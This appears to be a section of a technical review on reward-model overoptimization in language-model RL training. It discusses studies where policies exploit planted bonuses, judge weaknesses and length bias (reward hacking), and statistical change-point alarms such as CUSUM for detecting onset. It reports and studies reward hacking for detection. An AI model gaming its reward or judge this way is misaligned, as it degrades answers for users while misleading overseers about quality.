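Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted coefficients. Gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold reward of 1.8. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of a run.

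The gold reward curve is flat near its peak. At k times the peak distance, gold reward is k(1 − log k) times its peak value, whatever the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the step count, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. If gold reward peaks at step 200, it is still at 97% of the peak at step 250 and 89% at step 300, but only 61% at step 400. If an alarm came 50 steps late, little gold reward would be lost, but a team watching only mean gold reward would also find the decline hard to see.

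Forecasting the peak from early data is much harder, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. Cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had smaller values of β while α stayed nearly constant, so a better reward model delays the peak considerably. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL as a smaller one.

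The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Scores on a single prompt can be too erratic to show a turning point, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, one proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest, at −0.34, and among 30,000, an answer about a pothole, at 0.55.

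Gao and colleagues use length to explain why gold reward falls, though they did not track features. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to favor longer answers even at lengths where they are no longer better. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments of this kind. They also point out that their gold judge is a model, so their setting leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

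*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and varied the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more preference data gives diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the result does not show at which step gold reward would peak in a training run.

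### One planted feature at a time

A large reward model supplies a gold score but doesn't isolate the feature responsible for a decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that does. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores each response against a list of written criteria. CHERRL adds a bonus for one chosen feature:

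proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the response has the feature, otherwise 0)

One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gives the clean score, from 0 to 1, and another checks for the feature. The bonus is large enough that a mediocre answer with the feature can outscore an excellent one without it.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). They did four runs on each dataset, and each run gave a reward bonus for a different feature: certain words or phrases, a rigid output format, a warm closing tone, or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the proxy and clean scores stayed close together. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them in time.

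Runs that exploited a bonus scored lower on benchmarks than the run trained without one. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with no bonus. It scored 27.3 after training with either the word or the format bonus, and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The self-praise run ended at 36.1, but the word and tone runs ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting score. Those two runs would not count as reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, which requires performance to fall below that of the base policy, even though the bonus removed most of the improvement.

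### How CHERRL dates the onset

To test a detector, Wang and colleagues needed a reference step for each run. They calculate it as follows.

1. At every step, compute the gap between the mean proxy reward and the mean clean score.
2. Among responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, compute the percentage that match text patterns for the feature. Skip steps with fewer than 20 such responses.
3. Smooth both series by averaging over five steps, from two before to two after.
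4. Combine three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the percentage (15, 20, 25 and 30). For each of the 12 pairs, find the first step at which both series reach their thresholds.
5. Take the most common of the 12 steps as the onset, or the earlier one in a tie. The earliest and latest of the 12 form an interval around it.

The table gives the results, along with an odds ratio that measures how the feature related to success early in the run.

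| Run | Onset | Interval | Width (steps) | Early odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 | 0.53 |

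A narrow interval means the feature spread quickly once it started. In the HealthBench run with planted words, the feature's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. In the VerInstruct format run, it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the features are to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected the slow spread of the format. A monitor that checks every 50 steps could miss the whole transition in the HealthBench run but have several chances to detect the one in the VerInstruct run.

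The rule identifies when a feature spreads, which is not the same as when it decouples from quality. The gap in step 1 is exactly 0.5 times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of responses have the feature. Step 2 also measures prevalence, but with a threshold that responses with the feature reach more easily. They need a clean score of only 0.49 to reach 0.99, while other responses need 0.99. Neither measure depends on whether the clean score is rising or falling, or on whether responses with the feature are better or worse than others.

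Errors by the clean judge cancel out of the gap, but they matter when deciding whether quality has fallen. When two of the researchers scored responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. The clean score is also not a gold judgment under the definition used here, because it is part of the reward and the policy can learn to exploit the clean judge's weaknesses too.

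The reference onset also relies on information that a live monitor would lack. The centred average at step 301 includes steps 302 and 303, which delays any alarm by at least two steps. The most common of 12 crossings is not certain until enough of them have happened, and the interval is not complete until the last one, which means waiting until step 445 for the format run. Wang and colleagues use the rule only to mark finished runs, where these delays don't matter, but a live alarm could not be expected to match their onsets.

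Other researchers define onset differently. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts outputs that show a given flaw, are wrong according to gold answers and still satisfy the judge. Onset is the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of these outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. Because this rule requires the outputs to be wrong, it is closer to a measure of harm. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the point when at least half of a coding policy's attempts exploit a loophole. These rules could easily give onsets hundreds of steps apart for the same run, so detection delays from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

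### Early success as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps of each run to ask why the policy found some features sooner. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and computed

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successes / odds of the feature among failures

If the feature appears in 10% of successful responses and 17% of failed ones, the odds ratio is about 0.54. A value of 1 means no association. In the main runs, features with higher odds ratios generally had an earlier onset. The policy took at least 460 steps to begin exploiting self-praise, which was associated with failure, while the features with odds ratios near or above 1 spread within about 120 steps.

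The covariance identity would predict this, because a feature that accompanies good answers gains from both the clean part of the reward and the bonus. An early positive correlation with quality therefore doesn't show that a feature is safe, since it can speed up the growth that later causes problems.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) found a similar effect with no flaw in the scorer. Four reward models scored responses containing the keyword "AI" lower on average than responses with similar content and no keyword. But the policy wrote better answers when it used the keyword, so all four models gave those answers higher average rewards when picking the best of several samples, and selection would have made the keyword more common.

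The evidence linking the odds ratio to onset is weaker than the main table suggests. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the two is −0.83, and a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Two of the six runs had the same planted feature, self-praise, and they account for much of the correlation. The highest odds ratio is only 1.09, so none of these features had a strong early association with quality that it could later lose.

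The researchers also repeated two of the runs with different bonuses. They report that the relationship held, but their figures for those two runs indicate the opposite.

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset | Words on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.88, step 316 | 0.79, step 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, step 301 | 0.91, step 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, step 262 | 0.87, step 70 |

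With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the format had the higher odds ratio but a much later onset. Computing the odds ratio from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60 gives the same result at all three bonuses. This comparison is across two datasets, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but most of the original pattern also relies on comparisons across datasets.

Part of the association could also come from pooling, because the odds ratio combines data from different prompts and 60 successive versions of the policy. That bias would be strongest in the runs with early onsets, where the feature may already have been spreading while the answers improved. In the tone run, the window ended only eight steps before the onset.

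Starting frequency is another plausible explanation, and Wang and colleagues do not adjust for it. Under the idealised reweighting, the log-odds that a response has the feature grow at a rate of 0.5 plus the feature's difference in mean clean score. A feature that starts in 1% of responses and lowers the clean score by 0.1 reaches 20% of responses at an optimisation strength of 8.0. A feature that raises the clean score by 0.1 but starts in only 0.1% of responses reaches 20% later, at a strength of 9.2.

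*Which Loopholes Get Found?* supports this explanation with a judge built to accept any maths answer that lacked the required box. In one run, the policy was exploiting this flaw by step 150, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned a reward. Another policy, which had not been seeded at the start to omit the box more often, produced five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

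CHERRL also has only one run for each setting at the main bonus. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight coding recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 24%, and single runs would vary more. If chat runs vary as much, repeating the three earliest CHERRL runs, with onsets at 68, 91 and 116, could well change their order. The gap between those runs and the self-praise runs is probably too large to be due to chance. All of this concerns one small policy model, so the odds ratio is best treated as a hypothesis about which features to watch first.

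### Locating the onset from training logs

Because the onsets were known, Wang and colleagues could test whether a detector would find them without the clean scores. They gave a language-model agent each run's training log, including the prompts, rubrics, responses and proxy rewards, but no hint of the planted feature. The agent could read responses from any step, run its own Python analysis and keep a record of its hypotheses. In successful searches, it compared early and late responses, proposed a feature that had become more common, measured its frequency at steps in between, and then narrowed down when the increase occurred.

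For comparison, they gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and ran it with several models. They also tried simple monitors that used three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows the total error over the six runs. "Outside interval" counts only the steps by which a prediction missed the reference interval.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Outside interval (steps) | Runs missed |
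| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code tool, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code tool, Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Fixed-step monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed-step monitor with proxy reward | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 |

The best agent was off by 20 steps on average. Of its 120 total steps of error, 82 came from the slow format run, where its answer of step 383 was still within the interval. The comparison with Claude Code running the same Qwen model suggests that the specialised search procedure helped. The search procedure cost about five cents per run.

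The fixed-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. An invitation to "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single answer and is suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way. Giving the monitors access to the proxy reward did not help. On VerInstruct, they placed the onset of self-praise 146 and 188 steps too early.

These small errors are only limited evidence about live monitoring, because the agent had the complete log. It could learn what the feature looked like where it was most obvious and then trace it backwards. At step 100 of a live run, there would be no later responses to compare. In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps and reported the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

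Wang and colleagues also excluded from the evaluation the two clean runs, in which the policy never exploited the bonus, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. A detector biased toward finding exploitation might well mistake an ordinary change of style for it.

An agent can also identify the right step but the wrong feature. The agent with the larger Qwen model came within one step of the onset of self-praise on HealthBench but attributed the change to a formatting template. A team that then collected gold judgments on formatting would be testing the wrong feature. The agent is probably best used to suggest features and a range of steps. Rewritten pairs from those steps can then be used to test whether each feature still helps.

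### Rubric judges with their own flaws

A planted bonus is cruder than most real biases. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted no bias in *Rubric Dropout* and relied on the ordinary mistakes of a cheap judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the policy answered 1,000 questions from the hard part of HealthBench, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

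The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second run on science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. The training reward did not reflect these declines, averaging 98% in the first run and 95% in the second over the last 200 steps.

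Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole gold curve without changing its shape. That is correct, but a bias that depends on the feature could produce it. If the gold judge marks down long answers regardless of content, its scores will fall as answers get longer, even if their quality stays the same. This is a real risk in the science run, where every late response reached the length limit. The researchers acknowledge that errors that change with the policy would undermine their test. They point out that late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests that at least some of the decline in scores reflected a real drop in quality.

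The fall from the peak in the main medical run is no larger than the difference that can arise between two runs of the same experiment. Yang and colleagues repeated only two experiments, both of which trained a smaller model on the medical questions and left out about half of the criteria at each step. When they chose the criteria one by one at random, the two runs averaged 23.1% and 26.2% over steps 400 to 600. When they left out groups of similar criteria together, the runs averaged 25.1% and 25.9%. The peak in the main run is also the best of about 30 noisy evaluations, so it probably overstates how good the policy ever was. The science decline is far larger and much harder to attribute to chance.

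They propose leaving out criteria in this way as a remedy. A standard template earns reward less reliably when the set of criteria isn't fixed. At 8 billion parameters, dropping about half of the criteria hardly changed the peak medical score but raised the later average from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science, the later average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. Two runs with similar peaks and nearly identical training rewards can therefore score differently later, so a team monitoring training has to keep collecting gold judgments past the apparent peak.

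In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setting with an older policy, Qwen2.5-7B. They compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, and used three stronger models from different companies as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had accepted for the first time since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

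With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The policy trained with the weaker medical judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other medical policy was still improving at its last checkpoint.

This share is more sensitive than the total gap because it covers only recent gains, but it can rise without any increase in false credits. Suppose an unreliable judge wrongly accepts 40 new criteria in every interval. If it also correctly accepts 60 early in the run, the share is 40%. If it later correctly accepts only 20, the share rises to 67%. The proxy reward has become less informative whatever the cause of the rise, but you need the raw counts to tell whether the policy is exploiting the judge more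 or just improving more slowly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that uses no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those answers when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were in its instructions. Within each of their four main runs, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the weaker judge's reward was still rising when the runs ended. An error of 100 steps is four evaluations, so the signal is better suited to deciding when to collect gold judgments than to replacing them.

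The paper's last experiment gives reason to doubt the gold standard itself. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the final medical policy, trained with the stronger judge, to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

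About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer and contain more claims. Longer answers therefore tended to score higher on the rubric, even with a strong judge, while overall quality fell. A slope based on the panel's rubric scores could stay positive throughout such a run, and a team using it as the gold association would see no decoupling.

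## Change-point tests and alarms on the gap between reward and quality

A team can look for a change point after a run has finished or while it is still going. After the run, every checkpoint is available, and a long decline makes its start easier to locate. During the run, the team has only the checkpoints so far. An alarm has to go off before much of the damage is done, and it can go off when nothing has changed. A method that dates changes well in finished runs may therefore be a poor alarm. Wang and colleagues, for example, calculated the CHERRL onsets retrospectively.

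### Choosing a series and a scale

Each of these tests takes a series with one value per evaluation, where an evaluation is one round of gold judgments at a checkpoint. The meaning of an alarm depends on which series is tested.

- The within-prompt gold slope tests directly whether a named feature has decoupled. The gold judge's preference rate on rewritten pairs does the same.
- The win rate of the proxy's favourite among feature-matched pairs tests whether the rest of the reward still tracks quality.
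- The proxy–gold gap needs the fewest gold judgments, but an alarm on it doesn't identify a feature.

Mean gold quality alone is a poor statistic to monitor. It normally rises early in a run, so a chart that compares it with its starting level would not raise an alarm until the policy had become worse than the initial policy.

If the gap is measured in standard deviations of the starting checkpoint, its normal widening would set off the alarm in nearly every run. A team can instead use the early steps to estimate how much gold quality comes with each unit of proxy reward. If the proxy gains 1.0 and gold gains 0.5 over the first four evaluations, the team halves every later proxy gain before subtracting the gold gain. If the proxy has gained 3.0 and gold 1.1 by a later checkpoint, the rescaled gap is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4.

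This gap stays near zero as long as each unit of proxy reward brings as much quality as it did early on. But the effect of any error in the early estimate grows with the proxy reward. If the estimated rate was 0.5 and the true rate was 0.4, the gap would reach 0.3 by the same checkpoint even if the true rate never changed. The early steps also have to be healthy, and they probably weren't during the calibration period for Sahoo and Shenk's Regret Gap. Even with a good estimate, ordinary diminishing returns will widen the gap, so an alarm on it is a reason to examine the slopes.

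### Locating a change after the run

*Segmented regression* fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown point:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − ψ)

Here t is the training step, y is the monitored series and ψ is the break. The line has slope b before the break and b + c after it. The simplest way to find ψ is to try every candidate, fit the other parameters by least squares each time, and keep the candidate with the smallest squared error. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) dates a break this way and uses a bootstrap to get an interval around it. *Classification of abrupt changes along viewing profiles of scientific articles* (2020) describes a faster method for long series, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it. The user must choose the number of breaks in advance. Muggeo (2008) introduced *segmented*, an R package for these models, and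 according to its R-universe page, the current version also fits sudden jumps.

The best of many candidate breaks will nearly always improve the fit, even if the true series is a straight line. An ordinary significance test on c doesn't account for this search, so it finds too many breaks. The Davies test corrects for the search, and *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) describes its use on a possible kink in the relation between the brightness and period of pulsating stars. A team could also simulate straight-line runs with the same noise and count how often the best break improves the fit as much as the one found in the real data.

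The break marks when a feature's value starts to fall, while decoupling happens later, when its gold slope reaches zero. Suppose the slope stays at +0.20 until step 200 and then falls by 0.05 every 50 steps. The break is at step 200, but the slope doesn't reach zero until step 400. The fitted line gives both steps, and a report should specify which one is being reported.

Neither date will be precise if the change is small. Let σ be the standard error of the value from one evaluation. For a single series that jumps by Δ, a formula in *Dating the Break in High-dimensional Data* (2020) reduces to a 95% interval of about 11 × (σ/Δ)² evaluations on either side. That is 11 evaluations for a jump of one σ, 3 for two σ and 1 for three σ. In a run with 20 evaluations, the interval for a one-σ jump covers the whole run. The date of a kink can be just as imprecise. If the break is near the middle of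 a run of that length, the standard error of ψ is roughly 0.9 × σ/c evaluations, where c is the change in slope per evaluation. If quality rises by 0.1σ per evaluation and then falls by 0.1σ, c is 0.2σ and the standard error is about 4.5 evaluations, so the 95% interval covers most of the run.

### Stopping after consecutive declines

The simplest alarm goes off when the gold score has fallen k times in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed this rule for companies that fine-tune many customers' models on shared hardware. After two falls in a row, the scheduler stops the job, keeps its best checkpoint and gives the processors to someone else.

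The test of the stopping rule used a simulator with 200 jobs on 64 processors, repeated with five random seeds. About 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it rose until the end, apart from noise. With an evaluation every 15% of the run, 98.3% of the jobs the rule stopped were declining (precision), and it stopped 99.3% of the declining jobs (recall). The false-positive rate was 1.5%.

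That last figure seems to count every job that wasn't declining, including other kinds of fine-tuning that the rule never stopped. A comparison rule that stopped every RLHF job had a reported false-positive rate of 64.5%, so healthy RLHF jobs must make up about 64.5% of the denominator. Among those jobs, the false-positive rate for two declines is about 2.3%, which is still low.

More noise in the evaluation scores made the rule worse, but gradually.

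| Standard deviation of noise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The interval between evaluations mattered more for the savings. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% for every 15% and 0.7% for every 30%. With a peak after the halfway point and evaluations 15% apart, the second decline rarely comes before the run is 90% complete, so little computation is left to save. Requiring more declines leaves even less, and the rule stopped 93 jobs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and 2 with k = 4.

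The low false-positive rate depends on the simulator generating healthy runs whose scores keep improving, so a double decline requires enough noise to reverse the trend twice. Many real runs level off. On a level stretch with independent noise, any three successive scores have a 1/6 chance of forming a double decline, however small the noise is, because their six possible orders are equally likely and one of them is a double decline.

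The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of evaluations. Ten scores have 3,628,800 possible orders, of which 822,041 contain no two consecutive declines, so a flat run with ten evaluations sets off the alarm 77% of the time. Evaluating every 15% of a run allows six evaluations before the end, which gives a false-alarm rate of 52%. With 20 evaluations, the rate is 97%. Requiring three consecutive declines reduces it to 23% over ten evaluations and 47% over 20.

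Stopping a run while quality is flat may do little harm. But the alarm wouldn't be evidence that quality had started to fall, and a team that used it to date decoupling would usually mistake noise for the onset. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records. The rule's basic weakness is that it ignores the size of each fall, so a drop of a tenth of a standard error counts as much as a drop of three standard errors.

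### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, uses the sizes. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. To detect a fall, the team computes

C = max(0, previous C + (baseline − new value)/σ − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. C starts at zero. The *allowance* k (unrelated to the number of declines above) is subtracted each time, so C tends to drift back to zero while nothing has changed. The best allowance is half the shift that the team wants to detect, in units of σ, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains.

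Suppose the true gold slope for length starts at +0.20 per 100 tokens and falls to zero at evaluation 7, and each evaluation measures it with a standard error of 0.10. The fall is a shift of two standard errors, so k = 1. Bourazas's table gives h = 1.874 for an average of one false alarm every 200 evaluations.

| Evaluation | Measured slope | Shortfall in standard errors | Shortfall minus k | C |
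| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.24 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.13 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.29 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.06 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | +0.17 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.22 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.03 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 8 | +0.08 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | −0.05 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 (alarm) |
| 10 | +0.02 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The low value at evaluation 4 raises C briefly, but the next value cancels the increase. From evaluation 7 the shortfalls accumulate, and the alarm comes at evaluation 9. The change point is usually estimated as the evaluation after C was last zero, which is 7 here and is correct. The slope never falls twice in a row, so the two-decline rule would not have raised an alarm. No single value is three standard errors below the baseline either.

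An alarm from this chart does not establish that the slope is zero, because if the slope had only weakened to +0.15, the chart would still raise an alarm after about 34 evaluations on average. The values that triggered the alarm also tend to be low partly by chance, so the team should measure the slope again with fresh responses before declaring decoupling.

For a preference rate, the team can count wins and losses directly. Suppose the gold judge initially prefers the longer version in 65% of rewritten pairs, and the team wants to detect a fall to 50%. With 100 fresh pairs per evaluation, the longer version is expected to lose 35 times before the change and 50 times after it. At each evaluation, the formula Bourazas gives for counts adds to C the number of losses minus an allowance of 42.4, which lies between those two expected values. The team also has to recalculate the threshold h, because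 C is now measured in losses.

All of this assumes the team knows the baseline. If the team estimates it by averaging four early evaluations, the estimate will typically be off by half a standard error. With k = 0.5 and h = 3.502, the nominal time between false alarms is 200 evaluations, but the actual time falls to 56 if the baseline is a quarter of a standard error too high, and to about 22 if it is half a standard error too high. It is therefore worth collecting many more gold judgments at the start than at later checkpoints.

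### False alarms and delay in a short run

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls this trade-off the fundamental problem of the field. The table below shows the trade-off for k = 0.5. The delays come from an approximation in Bourazas's notes and include the first evaluation after the change. The chance of a false alarm is calculated over 20 evaluations, assuming a constant rate.

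| Average evaluations between false alarms | Threshold h | Chance of a false alarm in 20 evaluations | Delay for a one-σ shift | Delay for a two-σ shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.225 | 33% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.849 | 18% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 3.502 | 10% | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 4.389 | 4% | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.071 | 2% | 10.5 | 3.9 |

A common industrial setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a two-sided chart with this setting raises a false alarm every 465 points on average and takes an average of 10.4 points to detect a one-σ shift. That delay is reasonable for a factory that measures thousands of parts, but it is about half of a training run with 20 evaluations. If a feature decouples at evaluation 12, an average delay would put the alarm after the end of training.

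A cleverer detector won't solve this. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) cites Lorden's 1971 result that, when false alarms are rare, the worst-case delay is at least about

log(average time between false alarms) / information per evaluation

and Moustakides's proof that CUSUM attains the optimum. The information is the KL divergence between the distributions after and before the change, which for a shift of δ standard errors is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 4.6 evaluations to the delay for a one-σ shift, but only about 1.2 for a two-σ shift. The way to shorten the delay is to reduce the standard error, which depends on the number of gold judgments per checkpoint.

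Starting C at h/2 instead of zero also speeds up detection of a change that is already present when the chart starts, for example when a team has modified the reward, restarted training and wants to know quickly whether the fix failed. In the textbook's example, it cuts the delay from 10.4 to 6.35 and the time between false alarms only from 465 to 430. It usually doesn't help with a change that comes much later, because C will have drifted back to zero by then.

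A team can also make false alarms less disruptive by having each alarm trigger a batch of fresh gold judgments instead of an immediate stop. An average of 50 evaluations between false alarms may then be acceptable. About a third of unchanged runs would have an alarm, but a confirmation test with a 5% error rate would uphold the first alarm in fewer than 2% of all unchanged runs.

### Bayesian online detection

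CUSUM gives only an alarm or no alarm, while *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) computes the probability of every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. At each new value, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, and the prior probability of a reset is called the *hazard*. The algorithm weights each possible run length by how well it predicted the new value, splits the weight between growth and reset according to the hazard, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

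A simplified version, which allows only one change, shows how evidence builds up. Suppose the hazard is 1/20 and three successive values are each six times as probable if the slope has fallen as if it has not. After the first value, the odds of a change are 0.05 × 6 to 0.95, which is a probability of 24%. After the second, the probability is 70%, counting a change at either evaluation. After the third, it is 94%. The team can then choose an action by comparing the harm of stopping a good run with the harm of continuing a bad one.

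If a team knows roughly when similar runs went wrong, it can set a higher hazard around those steps instead of keeping it constant. Deng and colleagues built a simulator for coding policies that outputs a distribution of onset times, from which the hazard can be calculated directly. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the median onset for eight untried recipes with a larger model to within 11.3% on average. Surface features in chat may be less predictable than loopholes in coding tests.

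Adams and MacKay assume that changes are abrupt and that values between changes vary independently around a stable level. They demonstrated the method on 4,050 measurements from a drilled well, three years of daily stock returns and more than a century of coal-mining disasters. A gold slope that declines steadily over 20 evaluations fits these assumptions much worse, and with so few values the result will depend heavily on the chosen hazard.

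### Gradual declines and reused prompts

*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) recommends CUSUM for both gradual and sudden shifts, but the delays above are for sudden ones. Gold quality changes slowly near its peak. If it followed the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, peaking at evaluation 10 with a gain of ten standard errors, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 3.5 would not raise an alarm until evaluation 18, even without noise and with the exact height of the peak known. By then, 26% of the gain would be gone.

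The within-prompt slope of gold reward on proxy reward can give earlier warning, because it should reach zero when gold reward peaks, before losses accumulate. The slope of gold reward on a feature can also fall before mean quality does, although both slopes are noisier than a mean estimated from the same number of judgments.

If every checkpoint uses the same prompts, the errors are not independent. A policy that temporarily gets worse at a few prompts will probably still be worse at them at the next checkpoint. Subtracting a single starting measurement from every later value also gives all the differences a shared error. If all the measurements are equally precise, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5 from this source alone.

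Persistent errors accumulate in a CUSUM much as a real shift does. Bourazas gives an example where a correlation of 0.5 between successive values cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 to 38. The standard remedy is to model the correlation during a healthy period and chart only the residuals. Twenty evaluations are too few to fit such a model well. A more practical approach is to measure the starting checkpoint precisely, record how much results vary across repeated samples and neighbouring checkpoints in earlier runs, and choose h by simulating runs with that variation but no shift.

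The consecutive-decline rule also gives frequent false alarms when successive scores are correlated. If the score follows a random walk, with each step equally likely to be a rise or a fall, ten evaluations have an 83% chance of containing two declines in a row.

### Repeated looks at the data

A team could skip these charts and run an ordinary 5% test at each of 20 checkpoints. If the results are independent and nothing changes, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running each test at 0.25% would lower that chance to about 5%, but it would also make each test much less sensitive.

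*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on a related task, detecting changes in a judge model. The judge repeatedly scored answers that already had human labels, and the tests looked for a change in the difference between its scores and the labels. A rolling z-test, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, had a false-alarm rate of 8% after calibration, but it detected only 8% of changes to a slightly more lenient version of the judge. An *e-process* had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected 97% of the same changes. These results don't contradict CUSUM's optimality, which applies when the distributions before and after the change are known.

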